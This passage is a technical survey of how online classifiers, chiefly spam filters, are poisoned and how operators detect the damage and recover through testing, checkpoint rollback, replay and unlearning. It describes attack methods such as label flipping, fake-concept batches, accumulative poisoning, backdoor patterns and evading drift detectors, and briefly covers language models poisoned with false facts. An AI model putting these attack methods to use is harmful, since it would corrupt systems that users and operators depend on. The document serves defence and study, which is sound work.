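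In an extreme case, 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two labels, and each is scored on the same 1,000 test examples. If the answers of those that score below 50% are reversed and all 1,000 classifiers then vote, the vote will get about 79% of the test set right, but only 50% of any other examples. The vote does better on the test set because each score contains a little information about the test labels, even if nobody sees the labels themselves.

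The remedy is to release less information. In Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method, a program holds the test set and compares each model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the training data. If the two are close, the program tells the operator only that. Otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. In their second method, SparseValidate, the operator asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is at least 84%.

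A counting argument from the same paper shows why short answers help. If the results so far could have come out in only $N$ ways, they could have led the operator to at most $N$ different checkpoints, all of which can be included as candidates in the formula above. The table shows the result for 100 tests on 1,000 examples.

| What the operator learns | Worst-case error, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 checkpoints are fixed | 6.4 |
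| Pass or fail each time, with a new test set after the fourth failure | 9.7 |
| Pass or fail each time, with no limit on failures | 19 |
| The exact accuracy each time | 59 |

These limits are for the worst case, and an operator who isn't trying to game the test will usually do much better. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests a later, simpler alternative, which is to explore on one set of data and use the protected set only to confirm the results.

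### When contributors can see the test set

Suppose a perceptron with no bias term filters spam by its words, so each update changes only the weights of the words in that message. An attacker who can read the test set can send false reports about messages that contain only words absent from it. However many reports the attacker sends, every test score stays the same, even if the filter stops blocking a whole spam campaign.

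Harris and Waggoner's bounty scheme revealed part of the test set early so that contributors could check on the sponsor, but an operator who plans to reuse a test set needs to keep all of it secret.

Even if the test examples stay secret, outsiders who can see which versions the operator releases and withdraws can tell whether each one passed. An attacker may also know some of the examples from having written them. If the test set is a sample of real mail, anyone can send mail that might be included.

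### Drift and the old test set

Now suppose the traffic changes after an operator collects a test set in January. By June, the correct label is different for a tenth of the mail, perhaps because users have unsubscribed from newsletters that keep arriving. The January and June checkpoints each classify 90% of their own month's mail correctly, with the same accuracy on every kind of message.

| | January's test set | June's mail |
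|---|---|---|
| January's checkpoint | 90% | 82% |
| June's checkpoint | 82% | 90% |

The stale checkpoint scores 8 points higher on the old January test set, but it is actually 8 points worse. More test data from January would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) measured how much stale data can reduce the accuracy of naive Bayes, which keeps using every example it has seen. They compared the ordinary version with one that restarted from scratch whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. Resetting raised accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4% on a stream of electricity data and from 56.6% to 79.3% on forest cover types, where the ordinary version did no better than always predicting the most common class so far.

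These gains don't prove that the detector found real changes. Repeating the previous label scored 84.8% on the electricity data and 91.4% on the forest data, better than naive Bayes with or without resets. Neighbouring examples in these streams tend to share a label, so any rule that retrains often on recent data will score well. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that alarms can rarely be checked, because nobody knows when real data changed.

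They also show that apparent drift depends on which examples one compares. In their illustration, an average rises steadily from 0 to 10. The averages of the first and second halves of the data differ by about 5, while those of the first few and last few examples differ by nearly 10.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that monitor a classifier's results, explains that longer windows reduce noise but react more slowly. At 85% accuracy, the 95% interval is plus or minus 7 points for a window of 100 examples and 0.7 points for a window of 10,000, which takes a hundred times as long to fill. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that commonly used detection schemes can miss certain patterns of drift. For example, if traffic alternates between two types and each window covers a full cycle, every window contains the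 same mixture, so comparing windows shows no change.

### Telling drift from poisoning

A rise in the error rate can call for opposite responses, depending on its cause. If the data has drifted, the classifier is out of date and should learn from the new examples, but if the new examples are poisoned, it may be better to restore the old model. Many drift detectors are built only for the first case. At an early warning, the system starts storing recent examples, and at a full alarm it replaces the classifier with one trained on them. An attacker who sets off the alarm can therefore make the system discard a good model and train a new one on poisoned data.

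Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested an adaptive decision tree paired with five standard detectors on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. They poisoned the streams either by flipping between 5% and 25% of the labels at random or by inserting between 10 and 100 "false concepts", each a batch of 250 mutually consistent artificial examples that resemble a real change in the data.

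With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell but every detector remained usable. At higher rates, the standard detectors no longer triggered retraining at the right times, and in many cases accuracy approached that of random guessing. The false concepts did more harm with far fewer examples. One hundred of them contain 25,000 examples in total, which is at most 2.5% of a stream.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce typical examples and their labels, and raises an alarm when recent examples become harder to reproduce. It limits the influence of extreme examples and ignores features that look corrupted. It ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks. The size of its advantage is harder to judge, because they define their robustness score as a loss but treat higher values as better. On a stream of protein data with false concepts, the standard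 detectors scored between 0.17 and 0.26, and theirs scored 0.60.

The design assumes that attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the stream, while real drift keeps growing. A patient attacker can violate that assumption by imitating slow drift. As Hu and Duan warned, a detector that sees only the stream may then be unable to tell the attack from real drift.

Later evidence doesn't suggest that alarms have become much better at identifying poison. *Online AutoML* tested five tree-based online classifiers on network traffic. One, a Hoeffding tree, raised 13 alarms on unpoisoned data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped. No alarm in any label-flipping test coincided with a flipped example. When the poison was random noise in the features, one run produced 24 alarms, and only one coincided with a poisoned example. With 40% of the examples altered, alarms at random moments should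 have coincided with poison nine or ten times, so the method of matching alarms to examples may partly explain the low count.

A detector can still be useful if its alarms go to a person instead of triggering a reset. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied malware classifiers paired with a detector that sends the most unusual files, usually 500, to human analysts. An attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Some attacks that worked against the classifier worked poorly against the detector, which learns by different rules.

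To tell drift from poisoning, the operator needs labels that the attacker doesn't control. Progressive validation doesn't provide these, because attackers supply some of its labels. Instead, the operator can have staff label a sample of recent mail and run the old and new checkpoints on it. If the new checkpoint does worse than the old one on January's test set but better on the recent sample, it has adapted to real change and the operator should keep it. If it does worse on both, something has damaged it. If both checkpoints do badly on the recent sample, neither has adapted to the change, and rolling back won't help.

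### Harm that accuracy doesn't show yet

Even a large, recent and correctly labelled test set measures only whether the classifier's answers are currently right. In the earlier perceptron example, the first copy of a poisoned point lowered the score of the clean point $(1, 1)$ from 4 to 1. The classifier still labelled the clean point correctly, so measured accuracy didn't change. The second copy lowered the score to −2, which made the answer wrong.

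Larger models can fail in the same abrupt way. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that harm to a neural network can build up while its accuracy looks normal, then appear in a single update. In one simulation, that update cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%.

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), Zhu, Guo and colleagues addressed this with a defence that compares the current model's output on each incoming example with an old checkpoint's. The outputs differ even on clean examples, because the model has learned since the checkpoint, but they tend to differ more on poisoned ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system corrects the example before learning from it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for a model that began at 86.3%.

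| Defence | Clean data only | After the hidden build-up | After the final update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Limit the size of each update | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correct every example | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correct only suspicious examples | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new defence did best under attack, but limiting the size of each update achieved most of the improvement. The build-up was less well hidden than in the 2021 simulation. Without a defence, accuracy had already dropped by more than ten points before the final update, which a held-out set of 1,000 examples would have clearly shown.

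The measure can fail if the comparison checkpoint is too recent. In one network, when the checkpoint was 16 training passes old, the average difference was 0.83 for clean examples and 0.80 for poisoned ones, so the measure did not separate them. At 36 passes, the averages were 5.7 for clean examples and 14.5 for poisoned ones. Operators therefore have a reason to keep some old checkpoints even if nobody would want to restore them. The threshold has to rise over time because the differences grow for clean examples too.

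Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the measure and tried to avoid detection. This made the attack much weaker: as the attacker tried harder, the drop at the final update on a model without a defence shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. All these tests used neural networks that classify images. With a linear classifier, the comparison would take very little computation, since it needs only a second score for each message, but whether it would work there is untested.

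### Better checks

#### Testing by subgroup

Testing each group separately is the most direct way to detect a targeted attack. If a filter used to classify 17 of 20 invoices correctly and now gets all 20 wrong, it has clearly changed, and finding this out takes 20 labels instead of tens of thousands.

It is hard to know which groups to test. An operator who checks 50 groups at the usual 95% level should expect two or three false alarms each time. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the operator needs a stricter limit for each group. With 100 examples per group and 85% accuracy, that limit is about 12 points either way, which is still tight enough to detect the loss of a whole group. Testing all 50 groups requires 5,000 labelled examples.

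The check will still miss an attack on a group that nobody thought to include. RONI missed targeted messages in this way when its test sample contained nothing like the target. Disagreements between an old and a new checkpoint can suggest groups to add. If 100 of 300 disagreements involve invoices from one company, the operator can investigate those invoices without having had to guess in advance that they might be a target.

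#### Secret and refreshed examples

Because one test set can't serve every purpose, the operator can keep a fixed set for comparing versions over time and a regularly replaced set of recent examples for measuring accuracy on current mail. Staff have to label the recent examples without relying on users' reports, and nobody who supplies training data should see either set. A third set, opened only to confirm a final choice, avoids the errors that come from repeated testing.

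Replacing examples also limits what an attacker gains from a leak. If the operator replaces a quarter of the recent set every week, a stolen copy is useless within a month. But the refreshed set contains a different mixture of mail each week, so the filter's raw accuracy can go up or down even when the filter hasn't changed. To account for this, the operator can run an old checkpoint on the same examples and compare its accuracy with the current filter's.

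#### Measures other than accuracy

In *Online AutoML*, the Hoeffding tree scored 94.2% both on clean data and with 40% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy, precision and recall all match those of a classifier that always predicts the more common class, so the stable score is not evidence that the tree resisted the poisoning. About 94% of the examples belonged to one class, so the tree could score well without telling the classes apart. Averaging the accuracy for each class would have given 50% and revealed the problem on the clean data.

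For linear classifiers, shrinking scores can give a warning before accuracy falls, as in Margiotta and colleagues' model. An operator could count the test examples classified correctly by only a small margin and investigate if that number rises. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* develops a related signal, based on the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions, to detect changes in the data while the error rate stays stable. Drift that isn't caused by poisoning can also change both signals, so a change is a reason to have staff label more examples. The operator then needs those labels to decide whether to train the filter further or restore an older checkpoint.

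## Returning to a checkpoint and retraining on vetted data (2015 to 2026)

Once an operator knows that a filter is damaged, loading an older copy takes seconds. Deciding how far back to go and which later examples to retrain on takes much longer. The work also depends on the classifier, because an operator can correct naive Bayes by subtracting the bad examples but has to retrain a perceptron on the legitimate ones.

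### The recovery procedure

A full recovery has seven steps:

1. Stop the updates. The filter keeps classifying mail, and the operator keeps storing new reports, but the model doesn't learn from them. The operator also saves the damaged model, because its disagreements with older versions help to show which messages the attack affected.
2. Serve an earlier checkpoint. This choice is provisional and only has to be better than the damaged model.
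3. Estimate when the poisoning began.
4. Vet the examples that arrived after that time.
5. Replay the vetted examples, in their original order, from the last full checkpoint before the poisoning.
6. Test the result on recent examples whose labels the attacker doesn't control.
7. Resume learning, with new limits on reports. Without them, the attacker can repeat the attack.

Vetting usually takes the most work. Suppose a service receives 100,000 labelled messages an hour and has to go back four days. It would then have 9.6 million messages to vet. If one person can check 500 an hour, the job would take 500 people about a working week.

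A perceptron requires far fewer checks, because it changes only when its prediction disagrees with the label. Staff can run the replay and check only the examples that would trigger an update, dropping any with false labels. The final weights are the same as if staff had checked every message and dropped all the false labels, because the unchecked messages had no effect. If 2% of the messages would trigger an update, staff would need to make 192,000 checks, which would take ten people a week. In practice they would work in batches, because each decision can change which later examples trigger updates. This method doesn't reduce the number of checks for logistic regression, because every example moves its weights a little.

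### Finding the start of the poisoning

Poisoning can begin long before accuracy falls. In the earlier nearest-centroid example, a spammer needed 251 false reports to get messages at position 6 past a boundary that started at 5. At ten reports a day, the filter would keep blocking those messages for 25 days, and an accuracy test on them would not reveal the poisoning during that time.

The scores change much sooner. After ten days, the boundary has moved from 5 to 5.45. An operator who has found some of the affected messages can score them with every saved checkpoint to see when the scores began to move. Drift in honest data can move scores too, so the operator should compare that date with the reporting history of the accounts involved. An attacker can start with honest reports to look reliable, so an account's first false report may come well after its first report.

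If the operator restores a checkpoint that is too recent, some of the poison stays in the model, and vetting later examples won't remove it. Going back too far is less serious if the service has stored its reports, because each extra day only adds more checks, about 48,000 in the example above. Without stored reports, the filter loses everything it learned from honest users in the extra time, including how to recognise new spam campaigns. An operator who has the reports but is unsure when the poisoning began should therefore choose the earlier checkpoint.

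### How early and how long

Most research measures an attack by its number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that this is a poor measure when an attacker can pose as many users and submit as much as they like. They measure time instead. Let $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ be the first and last periods with poisoned data, and $t_{\text{end}}$ the period in which data collection ends. Then

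$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

If an attacker poisons a filter on Wednesday and Thursday, and the operator stops the updates on Friday night, the attack has an earliness of three days and a duration of two.

The earlier an attack began, the older the checkpoint must be and the more days of examples the operator has to replay. If the operator can tell when the attack ended, only the days during the attack need vetting. A service that keeps daily checkpoints for 90 days has a clean one for any attack that began within that time, even if the attacker sent millions of messages.

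All this depends on reliable dates. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can't set timestamps, though they can choose when to submit an example and may be able to block an honest example and resubmit it later. A mail service should therefore use the time its own server received a report, not the date written in the email, which the sender controls.

Wang and Feizi also propose a defence called temporal aggregation. In each period, the operator trains a new model on only the last $n$ periods of data, and the latest $k$ models vote on each input. With monthly periods, $n = 2$ and $k = 5$, each month's data is used to train only two models. If all five models would have agreed on a message without the attack, an attacker active for one month can change at most two votes, so the result stays the same however many examples the attacker submits. An attack lasting two months can affect three models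 and change the result.

The older models in the vote slow the system's response to change. Wang and Feizi tested the system on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, spanning 71 months, and used models trained on earlier months to classify each month's headlines. Most of the 41 news categories appeared in only some of the months. With five models voting, a new category can't win a majority until at least three of them have been trained on it.

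### Subtracting known bad examples

Two years before Yan and Zhang's work on the perceptron, Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, showed how to remove examples from many models without retraining. The model must depend on the data only through a fixed set of sums,

$$G_k = \sum_i g_k(x_i, y_i),$$

where each function $g_k$ is easy to compute. To remove an example $(x_p, y_p)$, the operator subtracts $g_k(x_p, y_p)$ from each sum and recalculates the model. The result is identical to a model trained without that example.

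In naive Bayes the sums are counts. In the first section's example, ten false reports raised the number of legitimate messages from 1,000 to 1,010, and the number containing "free" from 10 to 20. Subtracting ten from each count undoes the damage completely. The operator could also add the ten messages to the spam counts, so the filter learns their correct labels.

Cao and Yang tested the method on a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector for malicious JavaScript. Zozzle first uses counts to choose features, then classifies programs with naive Bayes. Poisoned data can affect both stages, so Cao and Yang corrected the counts for both. Removing a bad example took less than a second, while retraining took 26 hours. They changed only 21 lines of code.

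A nearest-centroid classifier with ordinary averages is just as easy to correct. If an average $\mu$ covers $n$ examples, removing $x$ gives

$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu - x}{n - 1}.$$

An average with a fixed step size $\eta$ needs more information. Each later example shrinks the effect of the bad one by a factor of $1 - \eta$, so after $s$ later examples the operator must subtract

$$\eta\,(1-\eta)^s\,(x - \mu_{\text{before}}),$$

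where $\mu_{\text{before}}$ is the average just before the bad example arrived. The operator has to have saved that value or be able to recompute it from a checkpoint. To remove several examples, the operator starts with the latest and leaves those already removed out of $s$.

Subtracting poisoned examples from a model can't recover honest examples that the damaged model kept out of training. If poison made Kloft and Laskov's detector reject some honest requests, for example, its average never included them, and the operator needs the original stream to add them.

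### Why a perceptron needs a replay

A perceptron's weights are also a sum of training examples, but the current weights determine which examples are added, so one false label can change how the perceptron responds to every correctly labelled example that follows.

Suppose the weights are $(3, 1)$ and four examples arrive, alternating between the point $(2, 1)$, falsely labelled negative, and the point $(1, 1)$, correctly labelled positive.

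| Example | Label | Weights after the example | Weights in a replay without the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 1) | negative, false | (1, 0) | left out |
| (1, 1) | positive, true | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 1) | negative, false | (−1, −1) | left out |
| (1, 1) | positive, true | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |

The two false labels subtracted $(4, 2)$ from the weights. Adding this back to the final weights of $(0, 0)$ gives $(4, 2)$, whereas the replay gives $(3, 1)$. The extra $(1, 1)$ is an update that the poisoned perceptron made to correct an error caused by the false labels. The replay doesn't make this update, because without the false labels the perceptron already classifies $(1, 1)$ correctly. The two sets of weights put the point $(2, -5)$ in different classes, since it scores 1 with $(3, 1)$ and $-2$ with $(4, 2)$.

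The operator must also store honest examples that caused no update. For instance, the point $(1, 2)$ with a correct negative label doesn't change the damaged weights $(-1, -1)$, which already classify it as negative. But the weights $(3, 1)$ classify it as positive, so the perceptron would learn from it in a replay.

Logistic regression has the same problem in a milder form. In the toy spam filter, three false reports lowered the weight on "free" from 1 to −0.72. Suppose an honest user then reports a message containing only "free" as spam. The filter is badly wrong about it, so the weight rises by 0.67, to −0.05. Adding back the 1.72 that the attacker removed gives 1.67. In a replay without the false reports, the honest report would have raised the weight by only 0.27, to 1.27.

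Cao and Yang recognised this difficulty and suggested that, for models trained repeatedly on a stored data set, one could remove the example's contribution and continue training until the model settles again. This took an average of 2.4 passes for a detector of malicious PDF files, compared with 42 for training from scratch. The method works best when training always ends at the same model, which is not the case for an online perceptron, because it sees each example once and its final weights depend on the order of the examples.

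### The cost of rollback and replay

*Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Haider, Nadeem and Rahman, 2026) uses rollback and replay as its standard of exact unlearning. The researchers studied two neural networks that control electric-car chargers and solar inverters on a simulated power grid. An attacker replaced the training labels with dangerous settings during epochs 900 to 949, where an epoch is 25 batches of examples. The researchers then restored the checkpoint from just before the attack and reran those 50 epochs with clean data.

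If the attack starts at epoch $e_s$ and ends just before $e_e$, with $B$ batches per epoch, they give the cost as

$$O\big((e_e - e_s) \times B\big).$$

Here that is 1,250 batches, compared with 75,000 for the full 3,000 epochs of training. For the charger network, the replay took two seconds.

The formula is simple because training stopped when the attack ended. If a model goes on learning after the attack, later updates depend on damaged weights, and the operator has to replay those too. The amount of retraining then depends on what Wang and Feizi call the attack's earliness instead of its duration, so a two-day attack discovered a month after it began requires a month of replay.

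The attacked controllers broke a physical limit, such as the available charging capacity, in 34.2% of test cases. This fell to 2.8% after the replay and 0.9% after full retraining. The rate was probably higher after the replay because the replayed model had only 950 epochs of training.

Haider and colleagues also tried to make the model forget by pushing its weights away from the attacker's labels, then training it on clean data. The model stopped producing the dangerous settings it had learned, but its outputs still broke physical limits in 18.7% of cases. Removing what a model learned from an attacker doesn't necessarily restore the correct behaviour, just as adding back the subtracted points didn't restore the original perceptron. Haider and colleagues' own method, which penalises violations of physical limits throughout, reduced the figure to 1.4% without a checkpoint, but spam filtering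 has no comparable physical laws to enforce.

They object to rollback mainly because the operator has to know when the attack began and still have a checkpoint from before it. They warn that operators often discover attacks on such systems weeks or months later. By then the service may have deleted the checkpoint under its retention rules, or the attacker may have tampered with it.

Checkpoints of a linear classifier are small enough to keep for years. A filter with a million weights takes up about 6 megabytes if it stores three 16-bit numbers for each weight. Keeping hourly copies for a week, daily copies for three months and monthly copies for two years would require 282 checkpoints, or 1.7 gigabytes. The stored messages take up far more space, and privacy rules may limit how long a service can keep them. To guard against tampering, the operator can keep copies on a separate system that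 the training program can't change.

### Shortcuts that start from an earlier checkpoint

Replay takes little computation for a linear classifier but can take a great deal for a large neural network, so researchers have looked for ways to use a checkpoint without repeating all the later training.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back $K$ of the original $T$ training steps, take $K$ new steps on the data they want to keep, and add random noise to the weights. Their checkpoint isn't clean, because the original training used the whole data set at every step. The noise hides what remains of the deleted data, so that the result is statistically hard to distinguish from a model trained without it. The amount of noise is proportional to

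$$\frac{m}{n}\,h(K), \qquad h(K) \approx (1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K,$$

where $m$ is the number of deleted examples out of $n$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. (The approximation holds when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.) Going all the way back, with $K = T$, is ordinary retraining and needs no noise.

Rolling back part of the way may achieve little under this guarantee. With $\eta L = 0.01$ and 1,000 training steps, rolling back halfway reduces the required noise by less than 1%, and halving the noise requires rolling back 93% of the way. The guarantee has to allow for the worst case because it covers very general models. In a test on photographs of faces, adding a fixed amount of noise also lowered a standard measure of how well the model separated two classes from 0.984 to between 0.948 and 0.953. Retraining from scratch kept it at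 0.984.

The noise protects privacy by hiding whether the model once learned from a person's data. An operator removing poison doesn't need this protection. If a filter trains on each example only once, a checkpoint from before the attack has not been trained on any of the poison.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a checkpoint to estimate how the bad data affected the model. They train the checkpoint on the bad data alone, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the current model's weights. This keeps what the model has learned since the checkpoint, which restoring the checkpoint would discard.

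They tested the method on language models that had learned false information about well-known people and other subjects. One model answered 64.8% of questions about those subjects correctly without the false information and 44.3% with it. Subtracting the estimated change raised its score to 64.0%. A second model scored 49.8% without the false information and 37.6% with it. Using a checkpoint from just before the false information was introduced raised the score to 47.8%, and using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier raised it to 45.7%. On another task, results were noticeably worse with very old checkpoints and with a checkpoint already trained on the unwanted data.

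In the perceptron example, this method trains $(3, 1)$ on the two poisoned points, which moves it to $(-1, -1)$, a change of $(-4, -2)$. Subtracting all of that change from the final weights gives $(4, 2)$, the same wrong answer as before. Subtracting three quarters of it gives $(3, 1.5)$, which is closer to the true $(3, 1)$, but the operator would need vetted test data to find the right fraction. A replay gives the exact answer and takes little compute for a model this small.

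### Recovering jointly trained models

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to its weights without sharing their data. If some of them turn out to be attackers, the operator can discard their updates, but can't retrain on the honest participants' examples without asking those participants to take part again. Their old updates are not a substitute for retraining, because they were calculated from a poisoned model.

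Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, describe an earlier method by Cao and colleagues that estimates what the honest updates would have been. The server stores the shared model and every participant's update from each round. Let $\bar w_t$ be the poisoned model in round $t$, $\hat w_t$ the recovered one, and $g_i$ the slope of participant $i$'s loss. Then

$$g_i(\hat w_t) \approx g_i(\bar w_t) + H_t\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t),$$

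where $H_t$ estimates how the slope changes as the weights change. A later method by Jiang and colleagues stores less and chooses how far to roll back.

The "free" example shows how much this correction can help. The honest report raised the weight by 0.67 when the weight was −0.72. At that point, the step shrinks by 0.22 for each unit increase in the weight. The undamaged weight is 1.72 higher, so the estimated step is $0.67 - 0.22 \times 1.72$, or about 0.29. The recovered weight is then 1.29, close to the 1.27 that a replay gives, while simple subtraction gives 1.67. A perceptron doesn't benefit from this correction, because its updates don't change gradually with the weights.

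The estimation errors can build up over many rounds, so Li and colleagues have participants calculate exact updates at intervals and again at the end. A stored update can also reveal something about a participant's data, so their method splits each update into shares that only a large enough group of participants can use to reconstruct it. In their experiments, the recovered model performed about as well as a retrained one, and recovery took much less time than retraining. The method still requires participants to know which of them were attackers.

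### When vetting misses some of the poison

Exact recovery requires finding every harmful example. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) measured what happens when the operator finds only some. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections of 50,000 photographs after poisoning 100, 500 or 1,000 of the images. Each poisoned image carried a small white pattern and a false label, so the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. The operator then identified between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

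They scored each remedy by how often the classifier afterward correctly labeled images containing the pattern, compared with a classifier trained without poison.

| Remedy | Poison corrected | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 |
| Remove the identified poison and retrain from scratch | 40.7% | +0.04 points |
| Schoepf and colleagues' method | 93.7% | −1.4 points |

Retraining did badly because the new model learned the same pattern from the remaining poisoned images. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Schoepf and colleagues' method finds the weights that matter much more for the identified poison than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them without retraining. Undiscovered poison relies on many of the same weights, so its effect weakens too. Even when the operator had identified only one poisoned image, the method corrected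 68% of the poison, compared with 19% for retraining.

#### How far this applies to linear classifiers

Removing only some of the poison can be just as ineffective in a filter based on word counts. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 attack messages raised the raw score of a rare legitimate word from 0 to 0.91, where 1 means spam. If staff remove 50 of them, the score falls only to 0.83. Removing 91 brings it to 0.50, which is neutral. Staff have to remove 100 of the 101 to get it below 0.1.

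A classifier based on averages recovers more evenly as false reports are removed. In the nearest-centroid example, 251 false reports moved the boundary from 5 to just past 6. Removing about half of them moves it back to 5.56, and the filter blocks the spammer's messages again.

With a perceptron, the number of poisoned examples that staff miss can matter more than the share they find. Under the assumptions of the cancellation argument, eleven well-chosen points reversed a perceptron whose longest inputs were ten times its margin. If an attacker submits 1,000 such points and staff find 98% of them, the remaining 20 are enough to reverse it, unless honest examples arriving between them repair the damage.

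A spot check can't rule out a low rate of false labels. If staff recheck 1,000 randomly chosen examples and find no false labels, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a stream of 9.6 million messages could still contain 28,800 false labels.

Schoepf and colleagues' method relies on a large network having separate weights for the pattern, and they found that it worked more reliably in larger networks. It doesn't transfer directly to a linear spam filter, which has one weight per word. If the attacker planted a made-up word, the operator can delete its weight and stop all the poison that depends on it, as Graham-Cumming suggested for rare words. If the attacker used ordinary words, deleting their weights would also remove what the filter had learned from honest mail.

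An operator of a linear filter can keep out unexamined poison by replaying only examples that staff have approved, instead of everything except the known poison. The filter then loses some of what it learned from honest examples. Staff have to check more than the labels, because attacks such as the dictionary attack use correctly labelled spam.

#### Newer methods for incomplete vetting

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report that existing methods get rapidly worse when the operator has found less than 80% of the corrupted data. Their method saves the gradient of the loss over the whole training set when training ends. Later, it subtracts the gradient over the data the operator wants to keep, which leaves the gradient due to the rest. It then moves the weights one step to counter the influence of the unwanted data, resets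 the weights most closely tied to that data, and trains on the remaining data. On a set of small photographs with 100 poisoned images, it corrected most of the damage even when the operator had identified only ten of them. On a harder set, another method did better but took much more computation.

An operator who no longer has the training data can't do any of this. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the corruption changed the weights, then reverses that change. This recovered much of the accuracy lost to false labels and almost eliminated attacks that used a hidden pattern, but the operator has to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

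*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) automates the search for poisoned training examples in a text-summarising model. The method finds examples that had an unusually large effect on the model, checks them for signs of manipulation, and trains the model to unlearn them. It recovered an average of 85.3% of the model's original behaviour. When attackers tried to avoid detection, for instance by using examples with a more moderate effect, it recovered 78% to 82%.

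All three methods were designed for neural networks and are most useful when replay would take too much computation or the data is gone. For a linear filter whose training examples are still stored, replay is simpler.

### Official guidance on restoring models

NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2, describes ways to limit poisoning, such as cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate bad examples. Operators are not required to follow it.

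The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is also voluntary but more specific about recovery. Under the code, organisations should track and protect versions of their models and data. Operators should have disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI, and be able to restore a known good state. They should also watch for gradual changes in a model's behaviour, including changes caused by poisoning. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

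Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. This is hard to apply to a filter that learns from every message, because each update is small, though 100,000 of them together may amount to a major one. An operator could follow the code by training continuously but releasing tested versions at fixed intervals, as Google did.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect its future inputs. The article lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't specifically require checkpoints or replay.

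The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary spam filter isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 wouldn't normally apply to it.
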